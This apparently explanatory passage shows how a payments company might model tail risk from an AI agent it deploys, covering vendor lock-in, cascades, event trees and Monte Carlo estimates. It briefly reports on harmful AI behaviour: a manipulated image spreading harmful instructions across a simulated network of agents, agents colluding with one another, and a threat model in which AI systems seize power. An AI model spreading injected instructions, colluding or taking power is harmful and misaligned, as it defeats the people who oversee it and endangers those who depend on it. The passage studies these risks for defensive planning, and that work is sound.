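The provider first decides how open its system is to inspection and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides whether to buy and how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and someone has evidence of it, the provider pays a penalty and the customer recovers some of its loss. The provider is only as open as customers insist, because more openness would just make penalties more likely. Its effort to prevent harm depends on how likely it is to be caught, which depends partly on the customer's monitoring.

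Switching costs matter because evidence is worth little to a customer that can't leave. In the model, a switching cost of *s* divides the amount that the customer can recover by 1 + *s*. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the provider does nothing, and its prevention effort *e* reduces this to 0.6 − *e*. The customer's monitoring *m* and the provider's effort then have to satisfy two equations at once:

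*m* = (0.6 − *e*) / (1 + *s*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*)

The 0.2 is the minimum level of openness. Burnat and Davidson solve the equations for switching costs of 1 and 9, and the same equations give the first and last rows here:

| Switching cost | Monitoring | Prevention effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
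| 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Lock-in doubles the chance of harm between the first row and the last, but half of that chance remains even when leaving is free, so Burnat and Davidson call lock-in an amplifier of the problem and not its only cause. Independent audits work better in their model because they produce evidence whether or not the customer can leave. In the example, a strong enough audit reduces the chance of harm to zero, although this assumes that enough effort can prevent all harm.

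Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers as an illustration and didn't estimate them from data. The model has only one provider and one round, so the provider can't lose future business through a bad reputation. In the model, monitoring helps a customer only by supporting its claim against the provider. But the payments company's engineers also monitor the agent so that they can stop it, and they would have good reason to keep doing so even if the company could never leave its provider.

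The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a provider that knows its customer needs 120 days to leave has less reason to answer complaints quickly. The company has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is the time to ask for an independent tester's right to examine the model.

### Do AI agents make it easier to leave?

AI may itself reduce lock-in. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI is pushing the cost of any measurable work towards zero. Much of the work of changing providers is measurable, including rewriting integrations, converting data and running old tests against a new model. If agents can do this work in a few days, a customer's threat to leave becomes credible again.

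Some companies already switch easily. The Decoder reports that Lindy, a 25-person startup, moved entirely from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save millions, and that its chief executive would move back if Anthropic cut its prices. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-July, Chinese models processed a record 58% of the text that American firms sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. A year earlier, American models had handled roughly 70% of the service's total traffic.

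Switching should be easiest for these customers. OpenRouter exists to make models interchangeable, so the firms that use it have already chosen not to depend on one. Lindy, unlike the payments company, didn't need the consent of 40 banks. In the payments company's plan, rebuilding the connections takes 40 of the 120 days. If agents cut this to four days, the replacement still takes 84, because the trials, the banks' approval and the contract take as long as before. Catalini and colleagues would expect this, since they also argue that people's capacity to check AI's work becomes the scarce resource as the work itself gets cheap.

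In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) doubts for similar reasons that companies will replace most of their bought software with their own. By a common rule of thumb, running and maintaining a program accounts for 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. If development is 30% of the cost and AI makes it 90% cheaper, the total falls by only 27%. Vendors can use the same AI to fit their products more tightly into a customer's routines, which raises the cost of leaving. A company that writes its own software with AI may also still depend on an outside provider's model to maintain it.

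So agents probably lower switching costs most where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. Klotz expects companies mostly to keep buying their regulated and critical systems, and lock-in adds most to tail risk in those systems.

### Lock-in of a whole society

Some researchers use "lock-in" for something much larger than a company's dependence on its provider. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post by the founder of Formation Research, uses it to mean that some feature of the world, typically a harmful one, becomes stable for centuries or longer. The post describes this definition as vague and hard to measure. Three better-known works propose ways this kind of lock-in could happen.

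*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how people could deliberately bring about lock-in using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Institutions have always drifted from their founders' aims because leaders die, successors disagree and later generations reinterpret the founding documents. With AGI, an institution could prevent this drift by storing its values in an AI system able to apply them to new cases, making exact copies of the system, and comparing the copies to correct errors. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

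They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It would require AI that reliably keeps its initial values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and more global power than any institution has ever had. Stability isn't necessarily bad, since most people would welcome a permanent end to slavery. A commenter on *Here Are The Pathways* similarly argues that concentrated power could turn out well in the hands of an AI with good values, while competing AIs could do terrible things. The post's author agrees but focuses on preventing the worst outcomes, which are easier to identify than the best ones.

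*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to lock-in that requires no plan or sudden seizure of power. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A government needs people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does more of this work, people lose the leverage of being able to withhold it. These effects could reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to shape laws that make it easier to do without workers.

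Kulveit and colleagues argue that the protections people would still have, including their votes, their property and the AI they could employ to defend their interests, depend on the same institutions whose incentives are changing. Governments that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because they need less from their citizens and many are unresponsive to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. The comparison makes the mechanism credible, but it doesn't show how fast AI would have this effect or whether people would notice in time to reverse it.

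*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines the lock-in of beliefs. Language models learn from what people write and repeat much of it back to their users. Those users, influenced by the models, write more text, and developers train the next models on it. Each round could strengthen opinions that were already common, including false ones. The researchers tested this idea in simulations with language models and in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In the conversations, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and the drops lasted.

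This is the only one of the three works with data on actual AI use, but the data have another possible explanation. A new version of a chatbot may attract different users, or people may use it for a narrower range of tasks, such as spreadsheet questions, without changing their beliefs.

Widespread lock-in could arise even if every decision leading to it made sense. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. A person who delegates work to AI without checking it saves time, whatever others do. If everyone does this, shared standards of accuracy decline and all are worse off. Hila thinks institutions can prevent this by setting rules for when people must check.

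Delegation alone doesn't amount to lock-in. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They call disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way back remains. They also insist that each step towards that point needs its own evidence, so showing that people are delegating more doesn't prove they have lost control.

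### What one deployment can measure

The payments company can't work out whether its agent is helping to lock in a civilisation. It can measure some conditions that would matter if many companies made the same choices:

| Route to lock-in | What the company can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| An institution fixes its values permanently | Who can change the agent's instructions, and who outside the company could overrule them | Whether any institution could hold power for centuries |
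| People gradually lose leverage | How many decisions people still make, and whether a customer can reach someone able to reverse one | Whether governments and markets will still need people |
| Models and users reinforce each other's beliefs | How much of the next model's training data comes from the agent's own past output | Whether opinions across society are narrowing |

The last row is useful even for payment settings. If engineers tune a new version of the agent on logs of the old version's changes, they may train it to repeat the old version's choices. A slightly short waiting time could become normal just because the agent has chosen it 10,000 times. A separate log of changes made by hand would give the engineers an independent record to compare the agent's choices with.

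Dependence across companies is harder to see from inside any one of them. Suppose ten payments companies use the same AI provider, and each has a tested exit plan that names the same second provider. Each plan works on its own, but if the first provider withdraws its model, all ten companies will request computing capacity from the second at once, along with thousands of firms in other industries. Each company can ask the second provider how much capacity it has reserved for them and how many other customers it has promised the same thing. A regulator could collect these answers from every firm and add up the capacity promised.

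## How are catastrophic cascades written into the threat model?

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and with what result. In a cascade, one failure causes others, so harm spreads beyond its starting point. To cover a shortage of backup capacity that hits ten payments companies at once, a threat model has to include the harm that comes after the first failure.

### The CrowdStrike outage

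In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay on AI and tail risk, reports that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

The computers crashed together because they all ran CrowdStrike's software and received the same file, so this was mainly a common-cause failure rather than one that spread from computer to computer. The cascade came next, when airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments, affecting people who had no dealings with CrowdStrike. The company soon withdrew the file, but staff had to repair many machines by hand because they couldn't start up to download a correction.

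Different measures limit the shared failure and the cascade that follows. In the CrowdStrike outage, the number of crashes depended on how many computers received the faulty file at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them first and waited a couple of hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. The harm from each crash depended on what relied on that computer and whether the work could go on without it.

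AI didn't cause this outage, but AI agents could fail in the same way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Agents that look unrelated could then have the same flaws, and one update could affect all of them.

### A map of what depends on what

The payments company can write cascades into its threat model in six steps:

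1. Draw a dependency map, which records what each part of the system needs in order to work.
2. Choose starting events.
3. Trace each event forwards until the harm stops spreading.
4. Pick the outcomes that nobody could accept, and trace each of them backwards to its possible causes.
5. Mark shared causes and feedback loops.
6. Name the points where someone could cut the chain.

A simple version of the map fits in a table:

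| Part of the system | What it needs | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The provider's model, the feed of banks' reply times, a login | Routine changes to settings |
| Engineers who approve changes | The same feed, time to read | The last check before a change takes effect |
| Alarms | The same feed | Early warning |
| Restore tool | The agent's login, an engineer who knows the tool | Quick recovery |
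| Payment system | Correct settings, spare capacity | Payments at all 40 banks |

*All details are illustrative.*

The feed appears three times and the login twice. A list of suppliers or an organisation chart would not show these shared dependencies, because nobody buys or manages them as such. The company can check the map by switching off one part at a time in its copy of the payment system and seeing what else stops. It should also record how quickly each failure spreads, because the engineers could cover some of the agent's work for five days, but a wrong setting can overload the system in 20 minutes.

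The company can find starting events by asking what would happen if each part of the map were missing, late, wrong or overloaded. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates a hazard from the event that releases it and the consequence that follows. The agent's permission to change 40 banks' settings with one command is a hazard rather than a starting event, because it could exist for years without causing harm. A false reading in the feed is a starting event.

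The list should include mistakes that look too simple for the agent to make. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on language models have uneven abilities, so one that handles difficult work well can fail without warning at something easier.

### From one wrong change to 40 banks

Since the company's fix after the red team's attacks, one slow bank can no longer start a payday failure by itself, but the shared feed still can. Traced forwards, with illustrative times, the chain might run like this:

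1. At 9:00 on a payday, a fault in the feed makes it look as though replies from all 40 banks are missing.
2. The agent concludes that payments are getting lost and proposes a shorter wait before the system resends them.
3. The automatic limit lets the change through because it is smaller than the largest step allowed.
4. The engineer on duty compares the proposal with a screen that shows the same missing replies, and approves it at 9:10.
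5. The system resends payments that the banks are still processing.
6. The extra traffic slows the banks' real replies, so more payments run past the new wait and go out again.
7. At 9:30 the system overloads, and payments stop at all 40 banks.
8. By the afternoon, wages haven't arrived, and landlords and shops that use other banks are also short of money.

The limit, the engineer and the resending all work as the company intended. Chin links such chains to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures interact in unforeseen ways because a system is complex and its parts are tightly coupled.

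The backward trace starts from the outcome, say eight hours without payments at any of the 40 banks. For that to happen, something must stop the payments and something else must prevent a quick restart. Payments could stop because of an overload, a data-centre failure, a decision by all the banks to disconnect, or records so corrupted that nobody dares to continue. The restart could be slow because key engineers are away, the backlog is too large, or the restore tool doesn't work. That gives 12 combinations, and the forward trace followed only one of the four ways of stopping payments.

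The backward trace also includes what people do after the failure. At 9:30, an engineer's natural reaction is to lock the agent out of its account, which also disables the restore tool. This emergency lockout, which everyone would approve of, could extend the outage from three hours to eight.

### Two checks with a shared weakness

Suppose that two checks each miss a harmful change 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that defeats both at once. Then

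chance that both fail = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081

The probability is now about 1 in 1,000, more than ten times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which represents the shared cause.

| Each check fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 | About 1 in 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
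| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 9,900 |

Shared causes of failure hardly matter when the checks are poor, but they matter more as the checks improve. A third check with the same weakness would add almost no protection, because the shared cause would make all three fail.

The formula assumes that the shared cause always defeats both checks and that their other failures are unrelated. It doesn't fit if one check's failure makes the other's more likely, for example because engineers read less carefully when they trust the automatic limit. The "tenth" is also usually a guess. Once the company has found a particular shared cause, it should estimate directly how likely that cause is. If the feed is wrong, the engineer and the alarms will probably both fail, even if each rarely fails on an ordinary day.

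An experiment with teams of AI agents gives some idea of how much a shared input can matter. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave the teams questions that require facts from several documents and planted errors in what the agents read. They tested three models, with the agents arranged in six ways, including a chain, a vote and a debate. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in an input that the agents shared, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

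Part of this gap reflects the number of agents that saw the error, but a bad feed would also reach several parts of the payments company at once. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. All the models came from one family and the task was answering questions, so the company shouldn't copy these percentages into its own estimates.

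People can share a weakness too, if they all defer to the same AI. Hatmi simulated a company of 200 employees in which AI makes people more accurate on average but makes their mistakes more alike. Average errors fell by 38%, while losses in the worst quarters rose by 56%. These figures depend on Hatmi's assumptions, including an 8% chance each quarter of a crisis in which the AI is less reliable. A similar pattern is plausible at the payments company, where several engineers might accept the same bad proposal for the same reason.

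### When each failure causes more

In the payday chain, resent payments slow the system, and the delays cause further resends. Suppose each delayed payment delays *m* others on average. One delay then leads to *m* more, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is less than 1, the expected total, including the first delay, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

At *m* = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A small change in *m* therefore affects the total far more when *m* is close to 1. An agent that shortens the wait slightly on a quiet morning may do no visible harm, but doing the same on a payday could multiply the delays tenfold.

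The formula fails in several situations:

- If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A real cascade still stops somewhere, because it runs out of things to break. No cascade can stop payments at more than 40 of the company's 40 banks.
- *m* rarely stays constant. It rises as spare capacity runs out, and falls when most of the parts that could fail have already failed.
- An average hides the extremes. If *m* is 0.9 and the number of further failures varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), 41% of cascades end with the first failure. Just under 2% reach 100 failures or more, and those few account for about a third of the average.

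The last of these matters most for tail risk. A company should usually expect to see 20 small cascades before a large one, but it might wrongly conclude from those 20 that the danger is minor.

Some attacks on AI agents seem able to push *m* above 1. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, for example, reaching a million takes about 20 rounds.

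The evidence on ordinary errors is mixed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* argues that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output without checking it as a human colleague might. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. However, GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and repeatedly changing an article's style tends to lose detail.

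*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported claims became less common along a chain of agents. Newer models answered questions on ten subjects, and each agent revised the earlier answers. In chains of three agents, the score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also slipped, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions seem to have removed or blurred some true statements along with the false ones. One likely reason for the better result is that each agent could see the original question and all the previous answers.

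Jamshidi and colleagues also model a chain in which each agent keeps a share *α* of the previous agent's errors and adds a fixed amount *δ* of its own. The error level settles at *δ*/(1 − *α*), which is the spread formula multiplied by *δ*. If *δ* is 0.05, the level settles at 0.1 when agents keep half the errors and at 0.5 when they keep 90%. Adding reviewers won't lower this level if they all work from the same ambiguous instructions.

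### Crossing a threshold

As the resends build up, the payment system passes from slow to overloaded. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies jumps of this kind in a simple mathematical model. A quantity *α* varies at random. Below a critical value *α*_c there is no loss, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state with a loss *Y*. Perrier's theorem says that for very large losses *y*,

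Pr(*Y* > *y*) = Pr(*α* ≥ *α*_c + *η*(*y*))

where *η*(*y*) is an offset that shrinks to zero as *y* grows. The chance of an extreme loss would then be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and a company could concentrate on preventing the crossing.

Taken literally, the condition on the offset makes a loss above any amount, however large, about as likely as the crossing itself, so every crossing would have to cause an unlimited loss. Perrier's main example doesn't meet this condition, because the loss grows with the distance past the threshold. A larger loss therefore needs a larger overshoot, and the offset grows. The model also uses no data from AI systems.

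The payments company can use a more modest version. It has to estimate both the chance of crossing into overload, which determines how often to expect a halt, and the recovery time, which largely determines the cost of each halt.

### Agents that respond to one another

Some feedback loops exist only when several agents run together, so tests of each agent alone would miss them. Suppose several of the 40 banks also use AI agents, which respond to heavy traffic by processing messages in larger batches. Replies then take longer, the company's agent shortens its waits, and traffic rises again.

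Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. They also describe conflict between agents whose goals differ. For example, two banks' agents might fight over limited capacity by each sending payments earlier and more often. The third failure they describe is collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete.

Their main historical example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders reacted to falling prices and to one another much faster than people could follow. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't start it. Chin adds that prices recovered within half an hour, and that markets had taken years to become so dependent on automated trading. The crash is good evidence that feedback between programs can be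 very fast, but weaker evidence about lasting harm, since trading could be paused and the market recovered.

### Where to cut the chain

For each link, the company can write down what would break it and what that measure would miss:

| Link | Possible cut | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The feed misleads the agent, engineers and alarms together | Engineers and alarms use reply times taken from the banks' own records | Errors in both sources |
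| One change reaches all 40 banks | Two banks receive it first, and the rest an hour later | Faults that appear only at full scale |
| Resends cause more resends | The system sends at most one resend for every ten payments | A wrong setting that does harm in another way |
| Locking out the agent disables the restore tool | The tool has its own login | Absent engineers |
| A halt leaves people without wages | Banks extend overdrafts automatically | People who are paid through other banks |

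*All measures are illustrative.*

A gradual rollout would have helped greatly in the CrowdStrike outage because each computer crashed by itself. It would help less here because the extra traffic from only two banks on the shorter wait might be too small to slow anything down, and the change would look safe. The cap on resends suits this chain better. It keeps *m* at 0.1 or below, so resending can add at most about 11% to the traffic, but payments that really are lost will sometimes wait longer.

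Hammond and colleagues suggest similar measures for networks of agents, including a wider mix of models, gradual updates, and automatic pauses or a return to earlier behaviour when activity passes a set level. Chin's pathways help show where such measures could go. Some risks are easiest to reduce at the source, by limiting a dangerous capability. When people want the capability that creates the risk, the safeguards have to come later in the chain, as they must for the payments company, which bought the agent to change settings.

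The part that looks most broken may be the wrong place to intervene. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it from the team's behaviour. They found the right agent 43% of the time by picking the one whose work had deteriorated most, and 77% of the time with a method that subtracted the effects of bad input from other agents. At the payments company, everyone would be looking at the overloaded payment system at 9:30, although the fault was in the feed.

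### Slow weakening and polycrisis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the decisive version, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms wear down institutions and infrastructure until a shock they could once have survived causes a collapse.

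Kasirzadeh describes four stages of a catastrophic cascade. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems, grows as its effects reinforce one another, and pushes the whole system past a tipping point. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical "perfect storm" in 2040. Years of disinformation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left societies fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts become wars.

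One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is evidence that a local shock can become global, but not that the damage would be permanent, which the hypothesis also requires.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument in three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. In this model, harms compound mainly because some of them reduce society's ability to deal with others. Repeated cyberattacks use up money and expertise, disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and rich people who can protect themselves have less reason to act. Bales describes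 three possible endings: power becomes extremely concentrated, people hand over so many decisions that nobody is in control (a route close to gradual disempowerment), or AI systems seize power from a society too weak to resist.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. The paper mostly leaves aside AI's benefits and the ways one harm might reduce another, such as a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation. It therefore gives a reason to look for interactions between harms, but no basis for quantifying them.

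The payments company can use the idea of accumulation without settling any of this. Suppose that within a year it mutes an alarm that goes off too often, loses one of the two engineers who know the restore tool, and lets a standby contract lapse. In the same year, two of the six banks that have another route for payments give it up to save money. None of these changes would trigger a review under the company's register, but together they could turn an ordinary fault in the feed into a disaster. The company could count the safeguards that are out of action and restrict the agent to one bank at a time whenever the count reaches three.

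### Do long scenarios persuade by detail?

A sceptic can object that each added detail makes a story like Kasirzadeh's more convincing, even though each extra event it requires makes it less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole has a 17% chance. At 50% a step, the chance is 0.4%.

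The objection is correct about any single story, and it applies strongly to the perfect storm as a forecast because so many particular things have to go wrong in it. A related complaint is that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is complex and that monitoring should reflect this. That is a fair defence of studying interactions, but it doesn't make the 2040 scenario any more probable.

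A chain's length alone is a poor guide to its probability, however, because some steps are almost certain once the earlier ones have happened. If payments stop at 40 banks on a payday, wages will be late, so adding that step to the company's chain hardly lowers the chain's probability. Giving every step an independent 50% chance would badly underestimate the risk.

The other reply is that many routes can lead to the same outcome. If there are 20 separate routes to a halt in payments, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year, the chance of at least one occurring in a year is about 2%. Bales's argument partly takes this form, since it needs several of the listed harms to occur but no particular one. Chin gives one scenario for each risk and no probabilities, so a reader who finds a scenario far-fetched has learned little about how likely the risk is.

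People can also misuse this reply. Twenty stories that differ only in superficial details describe the same route. If every story begins with a false reading in the feed, which happens once in 200 years, their combined chance can't exceed 1 in 200 a year, however many the company writes. Bales's three claims also all have to be true, so having many possible harms makes up for doubts about the first claim but not about the other two.

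To guard against both mistakes, the company can remove one detail at a time from each scenario and leave it out if the outcome still follows. It should then list the remaining routes under a single entry for the outcome and mark the steps they share, so that an event tree can later give each branch a probability without counting anything twice. The shared steps are also the best places to spend money on safeguards. For example, a cap on resends would block every route that depends on runaway resending, including those nobody has thought of.

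## How are the findings combined into one estimate?

An event tree is a diagram that starts with one event and branches at each safeguard that could work or fail. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. The payments company can use a tree to combine the numbers from its separate tests. The company worries most about a halt in payments at all 40 banks that lasts more than a day.

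### The payments company's event tree

| Step | Figure | Source | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes a setting | 100,000 a year | Planned workload | 100,000 |
| The change is harmful | 1 in 10,000 | Red team | 10 |
| The checks miss it | 10% | Red team | 1 |
| It reaches systems that all 40 banks share | 2% | Cascade map | 0.02 |
| Engineers don't restore payments within a day | 25% | Stress test | 0.005 |

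*All figures are illustrative.*

The company should therefore expect 0.005 such halts a year, or one in 200 years. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 5%. (The register also gives 1 in 200 for the payday failure, but this is a coincidence. That entry covers an eight-hour halt on a payday, whereas the tree covers a longer halt on any date.)

The tests have to measure exactly the quantities used in the tree. To estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, the red team needs a random sample of ordinary work that is much larger than its earlier 3,000 trials. Suppose it tested the agent in 50,000 situations from recorded traffic, and in five of them the agent proposed a setting that would have harmed at least one bank.

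To test the checks, the team hid 200 harmful settings among genuine proposals, and 20 (10%) got through. The register gives the automatic limit and the engineer a 1-in-5 chance each of missing a harmful setting. If the two were independent, only 4% would get past both. The measured rate is higher, probably because both tend to miss some of the same kinds of harmful setting.

The 2% comes from the cascade map, which shows that 20 of the 1,000 settings the agent can change affect something all 40 banks share. This is the weakest figure in the tree because it assumes that the agent's mistakes are spread evenly across all 1,000 settings. The 25% comes from 20 recovery drills. In five of them, payments still weren't moving after 24 hours.

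Each figure also has to be conditional on the steps above it. The drills should use faults that have got past the checks, since those may be harder to find and undo than the average fault. If the testers used obvious faults, the 25% is too low.

### When safeguards weaken together

Two of the figures could be badly wrong. If the checks share the agent's weakness, for example because they run on the same model, they might miss 80% of harmful changes. If the company has no manual fallback, its engineers might fail to restore payments within a day 75% of the time.

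| | Checks miss 10% | Checks miss 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% not restored within a day | 0.005 a year (once in 200 years) | 0.04 a year (once in 25 years) |
| 75% not restored within a day | 0.015 a year (once in 67 years) | 0.12 a year (once in 8 years) |

*All figures are illustrative.*

With both weaknesses, the frequency is 24 times as high, and the chance of at least one long halt in ten years rises from 5% to 70%. This combination is more likely than it looks because both weaknesses can have the same cause. Engineers who no longer change settings by hand get worse at recognising a bad proposal and at running the system without the agent.

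The company may not know which cell of the table applies to it. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the checks share the agent's weakness, and it still has its manual fallback, the average is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.012 a year. Two-thirds of that average comes from the case the company considers unlikely.

### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

Every input is uncertain, so the company should give each one a range. It can then combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each input's range, multiplies the values together, records the result and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The recorded results form a distribution.

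| Input | Central figure | 90% range | Share of the spread in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300 | About 30% |
| Missed by the checks | 10% | 5% to 20% | About 12% |
| Reaching shared systems | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | About 47% |
| Not restored within a day | 25% | 12.5% to 50% | About 12% |

*All figures are illustrative. The simulation draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.*

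The median is still 0.005 a year, but 90% of the results lie between 0.0007 and 0.038, or between once in 1,500 years and once in 26 years. Almost half of that spread comes from uncertainty in the 2% figure, so the company would learn most by checking how often the agent actually changes shared settings. Reviewing the logs for a few days might narrow the estimate more than another year of red-teaming.

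The average result is about 0.011, twice the median, because a draw five times too high raises the average much more than a draw five times too low lowers it. Multiplying the best guesses therefore understates the average frequency, which the company needs to calculate its expected loss.

A cautious assessor might instead multiply the worst ends of the four ranges, which gives 0.24 a year, or about once in four years. That is far too pessimistic if the inputs are independent, since all four would rarely be that bad at once. But if they all rise and fall together, only 5% of results exceed 0.24. The simulation can account for such links, but someone has to estimate them, and the number of pairs that might be linked rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, write that most current models of AI risk assume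 independence, and that this is rarely justified.

### A curve of loss against frequency

The tree has milder endings too, and the company can give each one a cost:

| Ending | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks catch the change | 9 | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| They miss it, and it affects one bank | 0.98 | £50,000 | £49,000 |
| It affects all 40 banks for less than a day | 0.015 | £30 million | £450,000 |
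| It affects all 40 banks for more than a day | 0.005 | £300 million | £1.5 million |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The expected loss is about £2 million a year, and three-quarters of it comes from the rarest ending. But the company will never have a year with a £2 million loss, so it would learn more from a curve that shows how often to expect a loss of at least a given size. Here, a loss of at least £50,000 is expected about once a year, at least £30 million once in 50 years, and at least £300 million once in 200 years. With both of the weaknesses above, the last two become once in six years and once in eight. The curve is then almost flat between £30 million and £300 million, because most failures that reach all the banks now turn into long ones.

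Each point on the curve means "there is an X% chance of losing more than £Y in a year". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims for this kind of output. When the inputs are ranges rather than single numbers, the curve becomes a band, which is usually widest at the right-hand end, where the losses are largest and the company has the least evidence.

### The chance that the tree is wrong

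A simulation can't draw a value for a branch that nobody put in the tree. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. Suppose a report puts that chance at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

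Some real estimates are far smaller than one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Such a figure can't be the whole probability of a disaster, because the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong is much larger.

For the payments company, suppose there is a 10% chance that the tree omits an important route, and that long halts would then happen 0.1 times a year. The estimate becomes

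0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0145

or about once in 69 years. More than two-thirds of this comes from a route that nobody has identified. If the company halved the share of harmful changes that its checks miss, the total would fall by about 16%. Halving the chance of an omission would cut it by a third, so the next month's work might be better spent looking for missing branches than improving the checks.

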